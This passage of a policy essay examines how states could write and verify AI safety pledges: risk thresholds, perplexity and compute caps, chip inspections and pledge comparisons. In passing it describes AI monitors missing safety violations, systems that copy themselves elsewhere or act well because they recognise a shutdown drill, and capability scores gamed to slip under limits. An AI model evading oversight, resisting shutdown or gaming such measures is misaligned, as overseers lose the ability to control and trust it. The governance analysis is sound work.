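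A day earlier, the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, had sent Burnham a letter on the state of the science. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Burnham read two other passages to MPs, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In one, the directors warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain about this.

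The letter also cited signs that people are doing less of the work themselves. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Developers increasingly use one AI agent to watch another, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. According to Faisal, when the institute evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it also saw written reasoning.

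Burnham published the letter himself and presented it as the reason to seek an agreement, so he was not hiding the gap between the promise and the science. His sentence is best read as a goal, and the risk is that governments will sign it as if they already knew how to achieve it.

States could make the goal more practical by regulating what people let AI do. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible and that governments should set limits on its use and consequences. A state can, for example, keep AI out of a nuclear command system without solving the general problem of controlling AI.

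Another is to promise a level of performance that someone can measure:

> Each year an independent body will order at least 3,000 unannounced shutdowns of covered AI systems. Operators will complete every one within ten minutes.

If all 3,000 shutdowns succeeded, the failure rate for such shutdowns would probably be below 1 in 1,000. The drill would not show what happens when a system has copied itself elsewhere, or when it behaves well because it has recognised the drill. But unlike a declaration about control, it would expose operators who have no working off switch.

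### What an unmeasurable threshold is good for

The best reply to these difficulties is that a threshold can guide decisions even when nobody can confirm that a state has met it. The Netherlands has relied on one for decades. After a storm flood killed 1,836 people there in 1953, a government committee decided that the sea defences of the most populous part of Holland should withstand a water level expected only once in 10,000 years. Nobody could wait long enough to see whether they did, so engineers extrapolated from past water levels. They put the level at five metres above the national reference level at Hook of Holland, and anyone can check the height of a dike against that figure.

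A government could use a risk threshold for AI in the same way, by working out which abilities would push the risk too high and then limiting those. Respondents to the Oxford survey gave this mild support (0.56). Converting the threshold into limits would be much less precise than in the Dutch case, because the risk of a large flood can be estimated from a long record of smaller ones, and AI has no comparable record.

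A threshold also shifts the burden of proof. Without one, a regulator that wants to stop a release has to show that the model is dangerous. With one, the developer has to show that it is safe enough, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The pledge could read:

> The national institute will approve a covered model only if the developer has submitted a safety case and at least six of nine independent experts judge that the model meets the risk threshold. The institute will publish each expert's estimate and reasons.

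A state would now breach the pledge by approving a model without six votes, so this is a process pledge that contains a risk threshold. Other states could check it easily. But an honest expert may be unable to conclude that the risk from any powerful model is below 1 in 10,000, and the threshold would then amount to a ban. People who think the danger is grave may welcome a ban, but a government should not adopt one by accident. If it sets a looser figure to avoid a ban, it has to tell the public that it accepts, for example, a 1 in 500 chance each year of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. Few ministers would want to announce that, which may be one reason why the Seoul undertaking has produced no number.

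### Judging the form

A pledge to keep the risk of a rare disaster below a set level is the hardest kind to verify. Other states could show a breach more easily than compliance. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the probability of a disaster within ten years would be only 0.1%, so a disaster in that time would be strong evidence that the state had broken its pledge, though that evidence would come only after the harm was done.

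Two states' pledges can be compared by their figures, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, only if the pledges cover the same harms and models and both states estimate the risk in the same way. Experts' estimates now differ so widely that the choice of expert panel could matter more than the figure in the pledge.

A pledge to keep risk below a level is closer than any other form of pledge to what people care about. A state that kept the risk below a strict level would make its citizens safer, regardless of what it spent or how it tested. But a state might keep the estimated risk below that level without reducing the actual risk.

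## Writing and checking a limit on capability or computing power

A government that cannot measure the risk from an AI model can limit something easier to measure, much as Dutch engineers turned a tolerable chance of flooding into the height of a dike. It can forbid a specific dangerous ability, cap a model's score on a test, limit how well the model predicts text (measured as perplexity), or cap the computing power used to train it. These limits are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to measure, and the easier ones are less closely connected to harm.

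### Named dangerous abilities

The most direct limit forbids models that can do a particular harmful thing. Companies already list such abilities. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It describes a test of this ability in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

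Such trials need many participants. Suppose 12 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 5 of another 50 succeed without it. The success rate is 14 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% margin of error is also about 14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points. If a pledge forbade any increase above 10 points, this trial could not show whether the model complied. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take more than 800 novices.

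A list of abilities also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. A developer that wants to release a model benefits when tests show weak abilities, so the state's own testers have to draw out what the model can do.

### Scores on tests

Standard benchmark tests are much cheaper to run than trials with people, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. If states had agreed a limit of 85% in 2020, it would have barred GPT-4 and its successors, but no model would have reached a limit of 95%, however capable it was.

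A test can show that a model is below a dangerous level only if the model fails it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by such upper limits on what their models can do. It suggests, among other things, testing models on problems nobody has solved. That would work for a while, but each problem has to be removed from the test once someone publishes a solution.

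An index that combines many tests lasts longer than a single test. The research group Epoch AI publishes one that uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. New tests can then replace old ones without changing the scale. Anthropic's own version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group. Most of those benchmarks are internal, and the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. States would need to run their own index, because a developer under a cap has a reason to make its model score badly.

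### How perplexity works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each step the model gives a probability to every piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual piece i. If that probability is always 1/8, the average is ln 8 and the perplexity is 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A limit on capability is therefore a score that models may not go below.

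Developers usually report the average before taking the exponential, which they call log-perplexity or loss. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, going from 0.99 to 0.68 lowers perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.0, so a small measurement error could matter a great deal.

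The perplexity score also depends on how the developer splits the text. If a model gives a sentence a probability of 1/64, the perplexity is 8 when the sentence is split into two pieces and 4 when it is split into three. Taylor and McCoy proposed a correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. For a pledge, the simplest remedy is to average over the number of characters, which is the same for every model.

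*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with a better (lower) perplexity score is not always more accurate.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also called for continued work on smarter AI. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company backed perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and tied the first threshold to people's continued ability to monitor AI systems.

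The post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a harsh but fair reading of the text, because no company could yet break the promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out three objections. First, loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Second, developers can change the loss figure by changing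 how they train or evaluate the model. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models support the objection about reinforcement learning.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
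| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have barred GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Those are all older models, and pretraining has since become more important again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's curve as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. A perplexity limit would therefore restrain a larger share of progress now than it would have in 2024.

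In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but would prefer one with more parts. They think later training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They also warn of an "overhang", in which developers keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. A company that then broke the limit, or was released from it, could catch up very quickly. Lorica (2026) describes the same incentive to break the limit in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worth having, and they answer Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning by proposing to add limits on it later. Kaplan would track several measures together, including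 overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### If states adopted a perplexity limit

Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would bind itself. If states adopted it, they would have to bind developers by law and also bind their own military and intelligence laboratories, which company promises do not cover.

They would also need a common way to measure loss. oaoage notes that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared collection of test text.

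Stopping developers from cheating would be harder. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so never produces it. This makes its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Inspectors would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would take skilled auditors who could read the training code and data. Auditors with such access may still be unable to show other governments what they found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

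An agreement between states could include a clause like this invented one:

> From 1 January 2028, no developer or public body in a participating country may train a general-purpose model to a loss more than 5% below that of the reference model. A joint inspectorate will measure loss per character on a secret collection of text. It will replace the text every six months and retest the reference model each time. It may read training code and data, and will run the test every two weeks during training. The participating governments may change the limit only by unanimous vote, and only after the inspectorate has published evidence that monitoring works on models at the current limit.

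The reference model keeps the limit constant when the text changes. The clause does not cover reinforcement learning, so states would need a second limit for that.

### Counting operations

The other measurable quantity a pledge could limit is computing power, counted as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this measure appealed to regulators because large runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track, and because for several years the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do.

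As a rule of thumb, training a model takes 6 operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data. The model uses about two of these to make its prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

The formula can mislead for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with the smaller parameter count and 18 times as many with the larger. A cap should therefore count the operations the chips actually perform. It should also add up all the training behind a model, including reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier version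 it builds on. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the cap by splitting one large run into several small ones.

### The draft treaty's cap

The most detailed proposal for a cap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Article I bans the development of artificial superintelligence and follows the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

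The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts runs above 10²² under monitoring. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would be slightly over the limit, and its developer could comply by training on 1.6 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the limit. Anyone can download many existing models, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using them, but it forbids further training of them above 10²³ operations.

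The United States and China would lead the coalition behind the treaty, but neither government has endorsed it.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. If training efficiency tripled each year, after three years the same computing power would do the work of 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3). A cap fixed at 10²⁴ operations would then allow a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when states signed.

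The assumed rate is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year and about 23 in three years, with a three-year range from 6 to nearly 150. The current rate is probably higher, since AI now does a growing share of the research. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

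Even at the older rate, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in about four and a half years. A run of 10²² operations could then produce what takes 10²⁴ today. MIRI estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do the smaller run in about a week, and no treaty is likely to enable states to find every group of 16 chips.

The draft treaty deals with this by allowing a technical body to adjust the thresholds and, in Article VIII, by restricting research into better training methods. Lowering the threshold is easier to write. To offset a halving every eight months, the cap would have to fall by about 65% a year, and the text could make that automatic unless the members voted otherwise. Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce, because a good idea may need only a few people and a small experiment.

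### Which checks are ready

A cap on computing power is easier to check than most limits because, as MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes, frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking, three based on people and three on hardware, that could each provide separate evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds physical inspections.

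| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | Feasible now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Nearly ready, but accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
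| National intelligence | Agencies spy on possible violators | In use already, but hard for others to confirm |
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but they are not yet secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs development |
| Sensors | Trusted computers re-run samples of declared work, while power meters help to show whether anything is missing | Needs development |

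Inspectors can therefore count the chips at a site today, but they cannot reliably determine what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. They still think states could verify many kinds of agreement soon if governments were willing to let inspectors in, because access can often replace technology. Restricting the flow of data in and out of a group of chips would need only small changes to existing equipment. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not use them efficiently in a training run spread over many sites.

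Methods that monitor chips' activity ultimately require inspectors to account for how the chips' time was used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. By MIRI's estimate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 269,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who had confirmed the use of 96% of the centre's time would still have 288,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, enough for a forbidden run.

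The draft treaty's cap is also low for these methods. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, whereas 1,600 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in a week. A higher cap would be easier for states to check, but it would permit more capable models. Secret runs spread over several small sites would be even harder to find, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards.

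### New START

Arms control offers a precedent for such limits. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the people who drafted MIRI's treaty, compares closing a data centre with decommissioning weapons under the START treaties between the United States and Russia.

New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and gave every missile a unique number. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. Inspectors picked a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which were covered to hide the design of the warheads. Inspectors checking a limit on AI computing power would need a similar way to count operations without seeing a company's code.

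The treaty also used a proxy, counting each bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry many. But missiles do not triple in power each year without modification, so the limits remained meaningful for 15 years. Missiles are also large and few, and verifying the treaty did not require knowing what anyone was doing with them from hour to hour.

New START ended because of politics, after its checks had worked for years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and the two sides extended the treaty in 2021. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to confirm this. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. A cap on AI could collapse in the same way, and the consequences might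 come faster. Building hundreds of missiles takes years, but a state with idle chips and several years' worth of unused training methods could train a far stronger model in months.

### What a limit achieves and what it costs

Computing power is the easiest of the four quantities for other states to verify, but they cannot yet verify it with confidence if a state is determined to cheat. Checking a perplexity limit would require a similar search for secret training runs, as well as auditors inside the companies. Checking a limit on named abilities would require all of this and a good test of those abilities.

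Caps on computing power are also the easiest to compare between countries, since 10²⁴ operations is the same amount everywhere. Limits based on a shared perplexity test would be nearly as easy to compare, but two governments could both forbid "help with biological weapons" and mean quite different things.

A ban on a dangerous ability, however, is more closely tied to reducing risk, because it directly targets a known harm, while a cap on computing power does so only indirectly. Baker and colleagues stress that proving a state followed a technical rule does not prove that the rule addressed the danger. But a strict cap also restrains abilities that nobody has thought to list, which matters if the greatest danger is a general one, such as losing control of a very capable system.

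The main objection to general limits is that they also block benefits. If OpenAI had stopped at a loss of 0.80, it would not have trained the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. Limits can also affect smaller scientific models. By its developer's account, ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took just over 10²⁴ operations to train, slightly more than MIRI's cap allows.

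Supporters of a cap reply that it leaves most of today's uses alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would preserve access to current, safe applications, according to its abstract. *Article IV* of a related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets anyone run training below 10²² operations without approval. It also lets the treaty's executive council authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and a protein model would be a good candidate for one.

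This is a good answer for existing products and specialised research tools, but it doesn't help with discoveries that would require a stronger general model. Lowering the cap to keep up with efficiency gains would also put more of the specialised tools over the limit each year. The drafter concedes in the talk that a treaty which prevents the danger and is verifiable may also require substantial sacrifices. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is without the cap, and drafters chose a limit so that they wouldn't have to estimate that probability.

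## Comparing the pledges of different states

Governments do more when they can see that others are doing their share. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, the European Union and Japan both offered deeper emissions cuts if other developed countries made comparable ones. Aldy and Pizer (2016), in *Alternative Metrics for Comparing Domestic Climate Change Mitigation Efforts*, argue that good comparisons encourage such offers because they let a government tell whether others have met its condition.

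Voters often think in the same way. Chilton, Milner and Tingley's *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment* found, in survey experiments in the United States and China, that people's views on foreign takeovers depended partly on how the other country treats foreign investors. AI safety may be an exception. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But the question was hypothetical, and voters might feel differently if China actually took the lead.

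### The case for a common commitment

Safety is partly a public good, because states benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose there are four states, and each gets 0.4 million in benefits for every 1 million that any of them spends on safety. A state that spends 1 million alone has a net loss of 0.6 million. If each state spends 1 million, each gets back 1.6 million, a net gain of 0.6 million.

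Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, argue that a state making an individual pledge spends alone, because raising its own pledge does not raise anyone else's. A common commitment applies one rule to every state, so each can say "I will if you will". Negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change looked for such a rule and considered at least ten formulas besides an equal percentage cut, but then let countries name their own targets. The EU had offered a 15% emissions cut under a common rule but settled for 8% without one.

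Cramton and colleagues favour a common carbon price, which they call a commitment because each country can charge it at home. A cap on global emissions is only a shared aspiration, because no single country can carry it out.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the argument in a Munich laboratory. Groups of four people, who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project, negotiated contributions to it under one of three procedures. With a uniform commitment, each person proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who had joined. With individual pledges, each person decided only their own contribution. With tailored commitments, everyone had to agree on a full list of different contributions.

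| | Uniform | Individual | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the negotiation | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| Average commitment, as a share of the best possible | 73% | 40% | 33% |
| Average contribution when nobody enforced the deal | 52% | 34% | 34% |

The uniform procedure worked because whoever proposed the least could raise everyone's contribution by proposing more. Tailored commitments did badly mainly because 57% of the negotiations over them ended without a deal. When all four people had the same wealth and interests, tailored commitments led to as much investment as uniform ones, so the uniform procedure's advantage came from the differences between the parties.

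Ockenfels helped make the original argument and test it, but the experiment was preregistered and the differences are large. The rule that the lowest proposal binds everyone is a bigger worry. Among nearly 200 countries, it would let one reluctant government hold back all the others, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a small club of major powers.

### When individual pledges do better

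The economist Bård Harstad reached a more favourable view of individual pledges by asking who would join. In the model in his paper *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020), each participant gives some weight, w, to the others' interests when deciding how much to contribute. This weight is 1 in a traditional bargain, where every concession depends on the others, and smaller when states write their own pledges. Each participant's contribution is proportional to w(n − 1), where n is the number of participants.

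If membership is fixed, a smaller w simply means smaller contributions. With 21 members, each contributes 20 units when w is 1 and only 2 units when w is 0.1. But a demanding bargain also gives states a reason to stay out. When they are free to do so, the number that join is about

n = 1 + 2/w

A traditional bargain then attracts three states, which contribute 1 × 2 = 2 units each. With w at 0.1, 21 states join and contribute 0.1 × 20 = 2 units each. Each state contributes the same amount in both cases, so the total is seven times as large with 21 states.

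This result depends on having many states worth attracting. Harstad shows that participants prefer individual pledges when many states matter and few would join a demanding deal anyway. In his illustration, a core group of 28 or fewer committed countries would prefer pledges that bring in all 195, while a larger core would prefer the demanding deal. The Munich experiment found almost no difference in participation between uniform and individual commitments, but it used groups of four, so it could not show much about attracting many participants.

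Frontier AI looks more like the small-group case. The United States and China produce most of the world's notable models, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) concludes that a treaty would be effective only if both countries joined. In Harstad's model, if only two or three states matter, all of them join either kind of deal, and the demanding one achieves more. That would change if developers could easily move to countries outside the agreement.

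### What carries over to AI

The public-good argument applies best to research and testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that some safety advances, such as risk evaluations and some verification methods, give little competitive edge and help everyone. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. A state can fund this work without waiting for its rivals, although it will probably fund too little of it.

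Pledges to limit AI capabilities differ from pledges to fund research because states are also racing one another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes race dynamics, in which competition directly undermines safety, from failures of cooperation such as free riding. A country that ignores a climate agreement saves money, but one that ignores a limit on AI might gain a military lead over those that obey. Making a pledge conditional on other states doing the same, and verifying that they have, therefore matters much more for a capability limit than for a research budget.

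AI has no equivalent of a carbon price, but each state could enforce a uniform cap on training runs within its own territory, as it can with a carbon price. A promise to keep the whole world's risk from AI below 1 in 10,000 would be an aspiration, like a cap on the world's emissions, because no single state controls the total.

Individual targets can also reward delay. If states expect to pledge cuts measured from their emissions in a future year, they gain by keeping emissions high until that year. Similarly, a state that expected a limit based on its own largest model would have a reason to train a larger one first.

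Public opinion could make a common rule hard to reach in China and the United States, where it matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Overall, respondents preferred international rules to national ones, but those in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference.

### A procedure and an invented example

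Pledges can be compared in four steps.

1. Sort them by form, so that budgets are compared with budgets and tests with tests.
2. Put each form into one unit, such as money per year, working days of testing or training operations.
3. Scale the figures to the size of each state's economy and to its part in frontier AI development.
4. List whatever cannot be scaled, instead of inventing a number for it.

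The three states below are invented. B has no leading developer, like most signatories of the September Call, but it funds a strong institute.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 20,000 billion | 2,000 billion | 10,000 billion |
| Frontier developers | 3, private | None | 1, state-led |
| Frontier models released per year | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Share of the three states' AI computing power | 70% | 5% | 25% |
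| Input pledge: yearly safety spending | 300 million | 120 million | 200 million |
| Process pledge | Test every frontier model from its own developers before release | The same | The same |
| Outcome pledge | No training run above 10²⁷ operations | The same | The same |

The spending pledges are already in one unit, so they can go straight to the third step.

| Measure of spending | A | B | C | Order |
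|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 300 million | 120 million | 200 million | A, C, B |
| Per million of national income | 15 | 60 | 20 | B, C, A |
| Per frontier developer | 100 million | No figure | 200 million | C, A |
| Per percentage point of computing power | 4.3 million | 24 million | 8 million | B, C, A |

Each state comes first on at least one measure. B has no figure per developer because it has no frontier developers, and the missing figure is neither a perfect score nor a failure. Dividing by computing power avoids this problem, since a country can have data centres without having a frontier developer.

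The choice of exchange rate can also change the ranking. Aldy and Pizer calculated that China's carbon emissions per unit of national income in 2012 were nearly five times America's at market exchange rates, but only about 60% higher after adjusting for local prices. If prices in C are 60% of those in A, C's 200 million pays for as many researchers as 333 million would in A, which puts C first on total spending. But chips cost much the same everywhere, so the adjustment should apply to salaries but not computing.

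Spending also has to be counted by the same rules in each state. Suppose 80 million of C's spending pays the safety staff of its own developer, while A's private developers pay their own safety staff. If that 80 million is excluded, C spends 12 per million of national income and falls below A.

The testing pledges have identical wording but require very different amounts of work. If each test takes five people 20 days, A needs 1,200 working days a year and C needs 400. B needs none, so it could close its institute and still keep its pledge. C's pledge has a different weakness, because the state would be testing its own developer and would have to punish itself for a bad result. Working days don't measure this weakness, so it belongs on the list of things that cannot be scaled.

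The limit on training runs affects A and C but not B. If A's developers had planned a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations and C's had planned one of 1.5 × 10²⁷, the limit would cut A's run by two-thirds and C's by one-third. These fractions depend on what A and C say they had planned, which both have a reason to exaggerate.

A state may achieve a real result without making any effort. Russia's greenhouse gas emissions in 2012 were 32% below their 1990 level, a bigger fall than the EU's, but Aldy and Pizer attribute this to Russia's economic upheaval after the Cold War. Similarly, if C stayed under the limit only because other countries refused to sell it chips, it would have kept its pledge without restraining itself.

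### Why treaties ask the same of everyone

The three invented states have made equal pledges on testing and training, but their efforts are not equal. Real treaties often have this flaw. Parson and Zeckhauser (1993), in *Equal Measures and Fair Burdens*, found that most environmental treaties require every member to do the same thing, even when the members' costs differ greatly. The 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling applied to everyone but imposed costs only on the nine nations that were still catching whales. In 1985, European countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% each, although later modelling suggested that it would be best for some to cut by as little as 2% and others by more than 80%.

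Parson and Zeckhauser explain why governments accept equal terms. Negotiators have to agree on only one number instead of one for each country. A common number also discourages extreme demands, because a state that asks others to do more must do more itself. Once agreed, an equal rule is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to expect the others to settle on it. A government that asks for a small exception risks reopening the whole deal. Equal terms are also easier to defend in a national parliament because they look fair.

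The main exception found was a European Community directive on large power plants, which required some members to make 70% cuts and allowed increases for others. Members met twice a week for five years to agree on it, even though they already shared institutions.

Parson and Zeckhauser doubted that equal cuts could work for climate change, because the costs were so high that the unfairness would block a deal. A strict limit on AI could fail for the same reason, since A might lose a leading industry while B lost nothing. The alternative is equivalent effort, in which states do different things that they accept as similar in size. For example, B might lend A and C 400 working days of expert testing a year, which would also give C's tests some independence.

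States have to agree on which pledges count as equivalent, and there are many possible measures. C2ES's *Comparability of Developed Country Mitigation Efforts* (2009) notes that even a few factors can be combined in many ways. State A would choose total spending, B would choose the share of national income and C would choose spending per developer, and each might sincerely believe its measure was the fairest. Parson and Zeckhauser cite an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and an absent stranger. The participants rarely kept all the money, but they tended to pick the principle of fairness that gave them the most.

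One remedy is to blend several measures in a formula, as the International Monetary Fund does when it sets members' quotas. Suppose the three states divide the 620 million they pledged in total, half in proportion to national income and half in proportion to computing power. A would owe 411 million, B 35 million and C 174 million. A's pledge would fall 111 million short and the other two would have pledged more than their share, so A would probably reject the formula. Negotiators on ozone-depleting chemicals dropped a similar formula in 1986 because its results were too far from what countries were already using.

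A simpler remedy is to compare only similar states. States A and C can be judged against each other on testing and limits, and State B can be judged against other countries that have money and experts but no frontier developer.

### Comparing a budget with a law or a limit

None of this shows whether B's budget is a bigger contribution than A's acceptance of a limit on training. There are three ways to compare pledges of different forms, and each can mislead.

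The most direct way to compare two states' pledges is to estimate how much each reduces risk. This assumes that experts can put both pledges on one scale. Chemists built such a scale for the ozone layer by working out how much damage each chemical does to it. The scale let Japan use more of one chemical in return for cutting others, and it helped to break a deadlock in the talks. A similar scale for greenhouse gases was harder to agree on because the ranking of the gases depends on the time period considered. AI safety has no such scale, and experts' estimates of the risk differ widely.

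The effects of pledges can also depend on one another. Suppose A's testing law alone would reduce the risk of a disaster by 10%, and B's institute alone would not reduce it because it has no access to models. Together they would reduce it by 40%, because the law would give B's experts access. B's institute contributes nothing if it is counted first and 30 percentage points if it is counted after A's law. Both figures are correct, so the estimate does not determine how much credit B deserves.

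Another approach is to compare what each pledge costs the state that makes it, as a share of national income. Aldy and Pizer consider cost the best measure of effort in climate policy. But calculating the cost requires an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge. If the limit on training costs A's economy 10 billion a year, A's total cost, including its safety budget, is about 0.05% of national income, more than eight times B's 0.006%. If the limit costs only 500 million, A's total is 0.004% and B is making the greater effort. A would have a strong incentive to publish the higher estimate because it makes A's effort look greater.

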